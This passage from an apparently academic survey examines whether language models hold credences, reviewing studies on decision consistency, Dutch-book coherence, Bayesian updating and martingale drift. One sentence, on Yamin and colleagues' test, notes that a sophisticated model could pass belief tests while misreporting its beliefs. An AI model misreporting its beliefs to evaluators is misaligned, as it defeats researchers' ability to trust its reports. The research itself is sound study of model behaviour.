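Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, made this comparison with medical cases. They gave a model some facts about a patient and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate context, without its earlier answer, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Two of the four tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. They tested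 Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning.

They assumed only that an agent with beliefs tends to choose the options that are better by its own standards, with some randomness. They didn't assume that they knew what the models valued. If the stated probability is such an agent's real belief, its decisions can't contain any information about the patient's condition that the stated probability doesn't, and as that probability rises, they must shift towards decisions that suit patients who have the condition.

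Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 that each of 100 patients has a condition, and 30 of them have it. Its stated probabilities look well calibrated. Suppose also that the model diagnosed the condition in 40 of the patients, of whom 20 had it, and that only 10 of the other 60 did. Its decisions then separate patients with a 50 per cent chance of having the condition from patients with a 17 per cent chance, while its stated probabilities are the same for both groups. Predicting each patient's condition from the stated probability alone would give an average squared error of 0.21. Using the decision as well would reduce that to about 0.183, an improvement of 13 per cent.

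In the experiment, a statistical test found extra information in the decisions for all 16 combinations of model and task. The improvement in prediction averaged 15 per cent for Llama and 5 to 6 per cent for the others, though the margin of error included zero for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In nine combinations, decisions clearly shifted in the right direction as stated probabilities rose. In six others, the results were compatible with no consistent shift. In the last, Llama on fever, the decisions moved the wrong way at some point.

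If a belief is a disposition to act, the stated number is not always the model's belief. In the example, it would be natural to say that the model had a credence of 0.5 for some patients and 0.17 for others but wrote 0.3 for all of them. Llama's result on fever is worse, because a number that doesn't guide decisions consistently isn't a belief on this view, however reasonable it looks. Passing both tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model that passes behaves like *some* near-rational agent with the stated beliefs, but that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while misreporting its beliefs.

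They also used the law of total probability to check whether each model's overall probability for a condition matched its answers about subgroups of patients. The mismatches were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor, and the models that did well on decisions didn't necessarily do well on this check. So a model can act on its estimates even if they don't fit together. If belief is a disposition to act, a model could have a credence about each patient even though its credences about different groups were incoherent.

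### One number behind many answers

If a model's reports are noisy, its belief might show up only in many answers taken together. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. Their test is close to interpretationism, since it measures how well a supposed belief predicts what a model will do.

They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each case they asked for a numerical probability, two ratings on verbal or numerical scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then inferred a single number from some of these outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outputs correctly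 about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined.

Some of the decisions bear directly on Goldstein's objection that desire has no role. Smolin and Wilder told the models to act if the probability was above one third, said that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. In all three versions, an agent that maximises expected value should act when the probability is above one third. When they changed the stakes, GPT-5.6 Terra moved its threshold close to the correct one in every version. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet.

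This is good evidence that the strongest model's estimates combine with what is at stake, as beliefs combine with desires. It remains good evidence even if, as Goldstein could object, the goals came from the instructions and weren't the model's own, because an employee who follows her employer's priorities still acts on her own beliefs. If belief is a disposition to act, the strongest models do have credences about these cases, because one state accounts for so many of their dispositions. It is less clear whether the weaker models do. Smolin and Wilder suggest that they have degrees of belief which don't correspond directly to probabilities, in which case the axioms might not apply to their numbers without some translation. Since all 16 outputs for a case concerned the same event, even the best results don't show that a model's credences in *different* events cohere with one another.

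It is also unclear whether these beliefs belong to the model or to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for the probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers on a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers given after one piece still helped to predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than decisions made after the same piece. So part of the disposition comes from the weights and part from the text the model has just written.

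### A choice that nobody wrote down

A model can't use the text of the conversation to keep track of something it has to keep secret. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten numbers, told it to choose one secretly, and had another model try to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After each question, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen, so the answer never entered the real game. They also ran a version with ten words instead of numbers.

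The table gives the percentage of turns at which the model's answer changed.

| Model | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71 | 33 |

With these older models, nearly every game included at least one change, and reasoning often made things worse. Random sampling can't explain most of this, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the developer allowed it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) argues from a similar game that language agents need a private working memory. But a transformer might manage without one. Information flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so whatever the model computes while reading the opening instructions stays the same for the rest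 of the game. Its later answers could in principle draw on a choice it made then.

GPT-4o's answers to the other player never contradicted one another, according to the model that Luo and colleagues used as a judge. An interpreter who saw only those answers might reasonably have said that GPT-4o had a number in mind. But someone who has chosen 42 is also disposed to say "42" when asked in private, and GPT-4o wasn't disposed to keep naming any one number. If belief is a disposition to act, GPT-4o had no settled belief about what its number was. So an interpreter's verdict can depend on how many kinds of behaviour she looks at.

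This result does not extend to a model's estimates about a patient. Nothing in the context records a secret number, but the patient's details stay there, so the model can arrive at much the same estimate each time it needs one.

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on about a thousand games, penalising it when its probabilities for the ten numbers moved away from its first answer. The proportion of turns on which its number changed fell from 37 to 14 per cent. But the model still contradicted itself in its answers to the other player in every game, as it had before training. The training made it more likely to repeat a number in private, but no better at answering questions as if it had chosen that number.

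## Whether a model's credences fit together at one time

Smolin and Wilder showed that a single number can account for many of a strong model's answers about one patient. The probability axioms also govern how credences in different propositions fit together. Researchers test whether a model's credences follow these axioms by asking it several logically related questions, which works even for events that haven't happened yet.

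### Early tests

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025, and half were about world affairs, such as whether Greece would have left the EU. For each pair they asked separately about $A$, $B$, "A and B", "A or B" and similar combinations, then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. Two of these sums are:

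$$cr(A) + cr(B) - cr(A \text{ and } B) - cr(A \text{ or } B)$$
$$cr(A) + cr(B \text{ and not } A) - cr(A \text{ or } B)$$

Psychologists already knew that when people give the probabilities, the first sum is close to zero on average but the second is well above zero. More generally, people's sums are too high when more terms are added than subtracted. The four models showed the same pattern.

Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian sampler. Suppose someone has a coherent underlying credence $\theta$ but can't simply read it off. She imagines $N$ cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior that favours middling probabilities. Her average answer is then

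$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the prior. If $N$ is 8 and $\beta$ is 1, this is $0.8\theta + 0.1$, so every term in a sum carries an extra 0.1. In the first sum the extras cancel. The second has one more plus term than minus terms, so it comes to 0.1.

On this theory, a model could have coherent credences and still give incoherent answers. But the pattern is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that answered 0.5 to everything would show the same pattern. Larger models and models at a temperature of 0 were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

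Other researchers turned single axioms into tests. Fluri and colleagues, in *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* (2024), and Paleka and colleagues, in *Consistency checks for language model forecasters* (2025), found that models' forecasts failed checks on negation and on monotonicity, the rule that an event can't be more probable than one it entails. Paleka and colleagues also showed that incoherent forecasts can be adjusted so that their average accuracy improves whatever happens, a practical use of the accuracy theorem. However, a set of answers can pass every check on a list and still break a rule that isn't on it.

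### The largest guaranteed profit

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) avoid this problem by using the Dutch book theorem as the test. They treat a model's answers as betting prices and have a computer find the bets that guarantee a bookmaker the largest profit. If the largest guaranteed profit is zero, the answers are coherent.

Their questions are about how far a stock will move on the next trading day. They divide the day's return by the standard deviation of the stock's last 60 daily returns, and call the result $z$. In one case, a model gave these probabilities for three events:

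| Event | $z$ below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or more | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ is between −1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| $z$ is between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| $z$ is between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

The block of zeros and ones is the incidence matrix, $M$. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$ and $b_i$ the bookmaker's stake on it, with a negative stake if he sells the bet. The bet costs $b_i p_i$ and pays $b_i$ if the event happens, so his largest guaranteed profit is

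$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i (M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The sum is his total profit in outcome $j$, the minimum is his profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is over all the ways he could bet. Without the limit on his total stake, he could double any guaranteed profit by doubling every bet. Since his profit in each outcome is a linear function of his stakes, finding the maximum is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

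In the example, the first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, but the third, which should equal that sum, is 0.8167. The bookmaker buys a third of a unit of each of the first two bets for 0.2611 in total and sells the same amount of the last bet for 0.2722. If $z$ lands between −1 and 1, he collects a third of a unit on one of the bets he bought and pays out the same amount on the bet he sold. If it lands anywhere else, no bet pays. In both cases he keeps 0.0111, the difference between the two prices.

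The same number measures how far the answers are from coherent. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which fit together apart from rounding. No smaller adjustment would work, because the three changes together must close a gap of 0.0334.

This holds for any set of answers. If an opponent picks a probability distribution over the outcomes before the bookmaker bets, the bookmaker's best reply is to put his whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from the opponent's. His expected profit is the size of that difference, so the opponent will pick the coherent distribution that minimizes the largest difference. In the original problem the bookmaker bets first, but by the minimax theorem the order makes no difference here. The bookmaker's largest guaranteed profit is therefore the smallest $d$ such that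 some coherent forecast is within $d$ of every answer.

The forecaster with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores 0.1 on this scale, because lowering each credence by 0.1 would make them coherent. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent scores 0, because her credences are already coherent.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date. They showed the models each stock's last 60 daily returns but not its name. The four ranges of $z$ can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The models gave a probability for each event to four decimal places, in a separate session each time. The researchers collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. Most of the answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose for closer study because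 it had looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data.

GPT-OSS-120B's mean score was 0.0021, about a fiftieth of the rain forecaster's, and rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of that. It scored at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The other models were less coherent, with means as high as 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. They included newer and more powerful systems such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts against expecting coherence to come with general ability. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's prediction, because nothing suggests that these models lost anything in training by giving incoherent answers about stocks.

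Accuracy varied much less. The models' Brier scores, averaged over events, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because the Brier score squares each error. The rain forecaster's average squared error per credence is 0.26. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce it only to 0.25, and credences of 0.7 and 0.7, twice as far from coherence, would raise it only to 0.29. A model can therefore be badly incoherent and lose little accuracy, especially on a subject as unpredictable as the next day's stock prices.

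Even so, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the actual returns, which would have helped their accuracy, and a model that had memorised the returns would also be perfectly coherent. The correlation also doesn't show whether coherence makes forecasts better or whether both come from careful reasoning.

### Linked questions and irrelevant notes

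GPT-OSS-120B scored as less coherent when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar gave it the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then about combinations such as both stocks falling sharply. Adding the combinations raised its incoherence score by 0.0024. That increase alone is weak evidence that the model became less coherent, because extra questions give the bookmaker more bets to choose from and so can never lower the score.

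They therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were connected. Every set included the four ranges for stock A. A linked set also paired one of those ranges with each of the four ranges for stock B, so the probabilities of the four combinations had to sum to the probability of that range for A. A dispersed set spread its four combinations over different ranges, so this requirement did not apply. The linked sets scored 0.00097 higher on average. A similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

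The score fell when the prompt listed how often past returns had landed in each range. It rose a good deal when the prompt instead told the model to count the returns in each range itself and then apply its judgement. It also rose a good deal when the prompt added the company's name and a news headline.

Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence more, in the worst case about tenfold. The researchers tried seven short notes from the person asking, and most of them, including one about having had coffee that morning, made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest effects came from a note saying that the person felt optimistic and one giving a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. The gut-feeling note would make the answers incoherent if it pulled them all towards 0.7. For example, a model that moved a tenth of the way from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.7 would answer 0.61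 and 0.43, which sum to 1.04 instead of 1. Optimism might be a sign that the person knows something about the stock, but even then the answers should be coherent.

Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times and got the same answer all five times for 95 per cent of them, so averaging the answers reduced the incoherence only slightly. This makes it doubtful that Goldstein's proof explains the result. The proof depends on the model spreading its probability over several answers, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer spreads it very little. If the model's probabilities were semantically coherent, as Goldstein assumes, its answers should have fitted together much better than they did.

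The incoherence score also depended on which questions were asked in the same query. It fell when each query asked about an event and its complement, but rose when each query asked about two less closely related events. When one query asked about all 14 events, the score was nearly zero, no more than rounding would produce.

### A model that answers in probabilities

A language model has to turn whatever it represents about an event into words, and some of its incoherence might come from that step. Jev, a system the company TypeSafe announced in September 2026, takes a description of a case and a question and returns a probability rather than text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared Jev with a language model, Qwen3.8-27B.

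The researchers used 160 cases, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the task was to say whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it was to say whether passages from a medical paper supported a "yes", a "no" or neither. They stated in every question that exactly one label applied. For each label $X$, they asked whether the correct label was $X$, whether it was not $X$, and whether it was one of the other two.

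They measured Qwen's credences in two ways. First, they used its probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word, the shortcut version of Hofweber and colleagues' ratio. Second, they asked it to write the probabilities down. The table covers the 480 pairs of "the label is $X$" and "the label is not $X$".

| | Jev | Qwen, answer probabilities | Qwen, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
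| Average sum | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 or both below | 32 | 200 | 57 |

Jev was the most coherent, but its errors were about five times as large as the differences between its repeated answers could explain. Qwen's answer probabilities were often low for both a statement and its negation. For the label "entailment", its average credence was 0.11 that the label applied and only 0.42 that it didn't.

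Qwen's two sets of numbers come from the same weights, but one set is too low on average and the other too high. So at least part of the incoherence comes from how the numbers were elicited, and anyone who claims that the axioms describe Qwen to within some margin has to specify which set they mean. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off, so it might do better with reasoning on.

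Jev's errors partly fit the Bayesian sampler. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent answers must average 1/3 for "the label is $X$" and 2/3 for "the label is one of the other two". Jev's averaged 0.380 and 0.624, both shifted towards one half by nearly the same amount, so its probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. But "the label is not $X$" means the same as "the label is one of the other two", and Jev's answers to it averaged 0.674, close to 2/3. The Bayesian sampler is a theory of how a believer estimates an event's probability, so it can't easily explain why the shift depends on how the event is worded.

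### Probabilities inside the model

Researchers can also look for coherence in a model's internal activity. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes on 12 models of up to 72 billion parameters to study how well a belief survives alongside a model's other opinions. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. To measure a belief's stability, they consider each statement the model doesn't reject and check whether the model's confidence in the belief stays above a threshold when that statement is taken as given. The belief's stability is the share of these statements for which it does.

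Measuring this requires conditional credences, so they trained probes on sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$" as well as on single statements. Each probe divides its probability among true, false and neither. "Neither" covers statements about things that don't exist, such as an invented city, and conditionals whose first part is false. The forecaster with the barometer gives "given a fall, rain" a probability of 0.4 of being true, 0.1 of being false and 0.5 of being neither. Her conditional credence is the probability of true divided by the total probability of true and false, which is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

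Dies and colleagues then asked whether the probabilities for $P$, for $x$ and for "given $x$, $P$" could all come from one distribution. For example, the conditional can be true only if $P$ is true, so it can't have a higher probability of being true than $P$ has. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21 per cent of pairs passed all the tests exactly. But the typical distance to the nearest coherent set was small, with a median of 0.015 for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the meanings of words. (These distances average over nine probabilities, so they aren't comparable with Andrews and Sarkar's scores.)

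Exact coherence is a strict test here. If $x$ has a 0.02 probability of being false and $P$ has a 0.01 probability of being neither true nor false, the conditional's probability of being neither must lie between 0.02 and 0.03. Almost any measurement error would break this rule, so the small distances from coherence are more informative than the near absence of perfect scores.

But the closeness may come partly from how the probes were trained. Dies and colleagues trained them on the correct labels for single statements, and on labels for conditionals derived from those by a fixed rule. A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would be coherent whatever the model believed, so training would push its numbers towards coherence, as it did for the probe that Burns and others rewarded for consistency. There is some evidence that the numbers reflect more than the labels. In 30 of 36 combinations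 of model and subject, among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more when a user challenged them, though most of these differences were too small to be statistically clear.

### One believer or many

GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the 14 questions conflict when each question has its own session but fit together when all the questions share one. Goldstein's distinction between the agent of the model and the agent of the context suggests two ways to understand this. The weights might contain one believer whose credences don't quite fit together. Or each session might start a new believer, so that the 14 answers conflict only as the opinions of 14 people might.

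The shared query favours the second reading. So does *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which found far fewer Dutch books within one dialogue than across separate conversations and suggests that separate conversations lack a lasting common representation. But coherent answers in one context are weak evidence that a model has coherent credences, because it can see its earlier answers while it writes the later ones. Someone with no opinion about a stock could write 0.40 and 0.38 for two neighbouring ranges, then add them to get 0.78 for the combined range. The shared query shows that GPT-OSS-120B can make its numbers fit, but not that it had coherent credences beforehand. Sharing a context doesn't help in itself, since loosely connected pairs made the answers less coherent.

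The second reading also rules nothing out when each session contains only one question. Any number from 0 to 1 is a possible credence in a single event, so a believer who exists for only one answer can't contradict herself. If we counted the television forecaster as a new believer every hour, we would have to excuse her conflicting announcements at six and seven o'clock for the same reason.

There are better grounds for treating the model as the believer. The conflicts come from its weights, which produce answers to different questions that don't fit together. Neither chance nor different evidence explains them, since the model's answers to the same question hardly vary between sessions and all 14 sessions contain the same 60 returns. A defender of the second reading could reply that identical contexts should produce identical believers, so she would expect the repeated answers too. But she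 would still have to explain why just asking about an event's complement should replace one believer with another.

Unlike the television forecaster, the model has no access to the answers it gave in other sessions. This may excuse its incoherence, if "ought" implies "can", but it doesn't make its credences coherent.

Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a case in one request, in shuffled order, and its answers about labels and their negations were exactly as incoherent as before. Jev's credences therefore seem incoherent within a single context, although the system may process each question separately even when they arrive together. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's design, so this remains uncertain.

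A sharper test would be to let a model reason about a stock, copy the conversation 14 times, and ask one question in each copy. The copies would share the reasoning but couldn't see one another's answers. The estimates that Smolin and Wilder studied depended heavily on the reasoning before them, so the shared text might well make the answers more consistent. If the copies' answers fit together much better than answers from separate sessions do, that would be good evidence that a context can have coherent credences of its own.

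### People asked the same questions

People don't set a high standard for comparison. In a study by Huang and others, Americans judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win each of several states shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person made 78 judgements, some of them about combinations such as Biden winning both Ohio and Michigan. Their probabilities for an event and its complement often failed to sum to 1, even when they made the two judgements in the same block of questions. Some also committed double conjunction fallacies, judging two events together to be more probable than each of the two events alone.

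Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 the same task and told it to answer as people with the ages, genders, education and home regions of 553 of the participants. Its probabilities for each event and its complement summed almost exactly to 1. It sometimes rated a combination of events as more probable than one of them, but never as more probable than both.

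The comparison isn't quite even, because the participants were predicting an election and GPT-5 answered five years after it. Still, GPT-5 was clearly more coherent than people on these questions, whereas the older models that Zhu and Griffiths tested made much the same errors as people. Each human participant was one person with a memory, answering in one sitting, and still gave incoherent probabilities. So conflicts between GPT-OSS-120B's answers across sessions are not by themselves a reason to treat it as many believers.

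## Whether models revise their credences as Bayes' rule says

Someone's credences can be coherent at every moment and still change in the wrong way. Suppose the forecaster with the barometer raises her credence in rain from 0.5 to only 0.6 when the barometer falls, and lowers her credence in a dry day to 0.4. Her credences are coherent before and after the change, but by Bayes' rule her earlier credences imply 0.8 for rain. To detect this mistake in a language model, researchers have to compare its credences with and without the evidence, and they need a standard for how large the difference should be.

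### One update in odds

The right size for an update is easiest to see in odds, the ratio of one credence to another. Suppose we know that a man's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and our credence in Austen is 0.2. The odds for Austen are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. He then mentions that he likes reading social observers, and we think an admirer of Austen is three times as likely to say this as an admirer of Shakespeare. This 3 is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the odds by it:

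$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 = \frac{3}{4}$$

Odds of 3/4 correspond to a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43. Shakespeare is still the better guess, because he was much more likely to begin with. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so our log odds should rise by log 3, about 1.10, whatever they were before.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests whether models satisfy this equation. A model is given a line of conversation followed by "My favourite author is", and the probabilities it assigns to the two names give the prior odds. Inserting the remark about social observers before the same words gives the posterior odds. The change in log odds is the observed update. For the likelihoods, the order is reversed, so the prompt names the author and the model assigns a probability to the remark. The log of the likelihood ratio is the expected update.

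The model supplies both sides of the equation, so we can compare them without deciding what admirers of Austen really say. But nothing in a language model's design makes the two sides agree, because they come from different strings. The likelihoods come from texts in which the name precedes the remark, and the posterior comes from texts in which the name follows it.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates. It is 1 if the observed updates, plotted against the expected ones, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. GPT-4o wrote the test material for ten categories, such as authors and schools of philosophy, each with at least five candidates, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. This produced 6,460 comparisons per model. The researchers tested models with only pretraining from five families,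 none with more than about 15 billion parameters. The table shows a larger model from each family.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

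Larger models did better, with a correlation of 0.906 across all the models between the coefficient and the logarithm of the parameter count. The coefficient also rose with scores on four of six standard tests of ability, including hard mathematics and graduate-level science. The Pythia models seemed to improve with longer training too, but that trend was not statistically significant.

### Updates of half the right size

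A correlation measures how closely updates fit a line, but not how steep the line is. Suppose a model always moves its log odds by exactly half the right amount. In the example, it would multiply the odds by the square root of 3 and end up with a credence of 0.30 in Austen instead of 0.43. After four independent remarks of the same strength, its credence would be 0.69, while a Bayesian's would be 0.95. The model's Bayesian Coherence Coefficient would still be 1, as would that of a model that always moved its log odds three times as far as it should.

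The gradient in the table is the slope of the best-fitting line. It measures how far a model moves relative to how far it should, which the coefficient misses, and it should be 1. Every model had a gradient below 1, and Qwen's was 0.482, close to that of a model that always moves half as far as it should. Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, because errors in the expected updates would flatten the line even if the model updated correctly. The gradient was lowest where the evidence was very improbable text, and the researchers suspect that this improbability partly explains the shortfall.

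They had good reason to prefer a correlation. Their first measure, the average squared difference between expected and observed updates, gives a perfect score to a model that assigns every word the same probability, because its likelihood ratios are all 1 and its credences never change. They suggest this may be why Fluri and colleagues, who measured errors, found no improvement in Bayesian updating between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reporting the gradient and the correlation together avoids both problems. By these measures, the larger of these models usually updated in the right direction, but by far too little.

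### The martingale test

Another test requires no likelihoods. It checks whether a model's forecasts drift when the model has learned nothing. The forecaster with the uniform prior over coins gives heads a probability of 2/3 after three heads in four tosses. If the fifth toss lands heads, her next forecast will be 5/7, and if it lands tails, 4/7. By her own credences, the average of the two is

$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{4}{7} = \frac{14}{21} = \frac{2}{3}$$

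which is the forecast she has now. This makes sense, because if she expected her forecast to rise, she would already have a reason to raise it. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale.

Now suppose a model also forecasts a 2/3 chance of heads on the fifth toss, but would move to 0.80 after heads and 0.60 after tails. Weighted by the model's own forecast, these average about 0.73. If the model generated the fifth toss itself and then read it back, its forecast would rise on average without any new evidence about the coin.

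*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) looks for this kind of drift in models up to GPT-4. In its motivating example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest. The forecast for the next patient shouldn't depend on whether the model first generates results for some of the others.

In their simplest experiment, they gave models 50 tosses of a coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads and had them continue the sequence many times. They then compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. With continuations of 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, though GPT-4 often didn't. With continuations of 100 tosses, models fell outside the range more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5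 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Long continuations are a harsh test. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each toss, it has a 22 per cent chance of going wrong at least once in 25 tosses and a 63 per cent chance in 100. Falck and colleagues recognised this and put more weight on short continuations.

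Passing the test proves little by itself, because a forecaster who never moves from 0.5 also passes. Falck and colleagues therefore checked whether the models became more certain about the coin as they saw more tosses. They measured this by how much the share of heads varied between continuations. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the variation shrank more slowly than it would for a Bayesian. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

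### What a drifting forecast rules out

Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in context is not Bayesian. Their results support a narrower claim, because the martingale property depends on two separate conditions. The first is the law of total probability, under which the forecaster's present credence in heads on the sixth toss equals the average of the credences she might have after seeing the fifth. The second is that she now gives heads the same probability on the sixth toss as on the fifth. This holds if she treats the tosses as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect a sequence's probability.

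A coherent believer can reject exchangeability. Suppose someone is certain that wear raises a coin's chance of heads by 0.01 with each toss. Her forecast will rise steadily, even though she violates no axiom and conditionalises on every toss. But she isn't learning about a coin with a fixed bias. De Finetti proved that treating an endless series of tosses as exchangeable amounts to having a prior over fixed biases and conditionalising on the results. So a violation of the martingale property rules out only Bayesian learning about a fixed bias.

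Testing a language model on lists of zeros and ones can't show that it is incoherent over strings, because over strings even a model with random weights conditionalises perfectly on its context. A model trained on documents, in which order usually matters, might also have some reason to doubt that such a list records independent tosses.

This defence doesn't help the drug company, which knows that the order of its patients is irrelevant because it designed the trial that way. Forecasts that depend on the order are the wrong ones for it to use, even if some strange prior would make them rational. According to Filbry and colleagues, later work by Chlon and others found that models are Bayesian only on average over different orderings of the evidence. A user normally supplies the evidence in just one order.

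### Repeated answers to one question

In a 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues extended the martingale test from coins to multiple-choice questions. They told Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question repeatedly in one context, and recorded the probability of each option before every answer. A model's earlier answers contain no new information about the question, so its probabilities shouldn't shift on average. Llama's probabilities shifted a good deal over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

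Kim and colleagues' simplest remedy is to ask the model the same question several times in separate contexts and paste those answers into the prompt before the sequence begins. This removed most of the early drift. They also fine-tuned the models to make their early probabilities match the average of their later ones, which reduced the drift further. The two remedies worked best together.

Llama's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions was only 50 per cent in the sequences without pasted answers. With five pasted answers it was 78 per cent, the same as when the researchers asked each question once in the ordinary way. The effect on calibration was less consistent. On the same questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.107 for ordinary answers, 0.197 with five pasted answers, and 0.067 with both remedies. Kim and colleagues accept that removing drift doesn't guarantee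 good calibration.

The settled probabilities probably don't reveal what the model believed all along, although Kim and colleagues suggest they do. Suppose a model copied itself, giving each option a probability equal to its share of the answers so far. After three As in four answers, it would give A a probability of 3/4. Its next probability for A would be 4/5 after another A and 3/5 after anything else, and the average of these, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is again 3/4. This model would pass the martingale test without using the question. The real model may be doing something similar, since Kim and colleagues themselves say the drift stops because the model responds to the record of its earlier answers.

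### Changing the weights

A model can also learn through changes to its weights. Developers sometimes use model editing to correct a single fact this way, and hope that the model will adjust its other beliefs to match. The right adjustment is hard to determine because it depends on the model's prior. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, we might conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, and the right credence in each possibility depends on our prior. Nobody knows an ordinary language model's prior precisely enough to check whether it has adjusted its credences correctly.

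Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, avoided this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on an artificial world. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about people and things from the database Wikidata, and they controlled how some facts depended on others, such as how a person's probable occupation depended on where she had studied. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus so they could calculate exactly what a believer with that evidence should conclude from a new fact.

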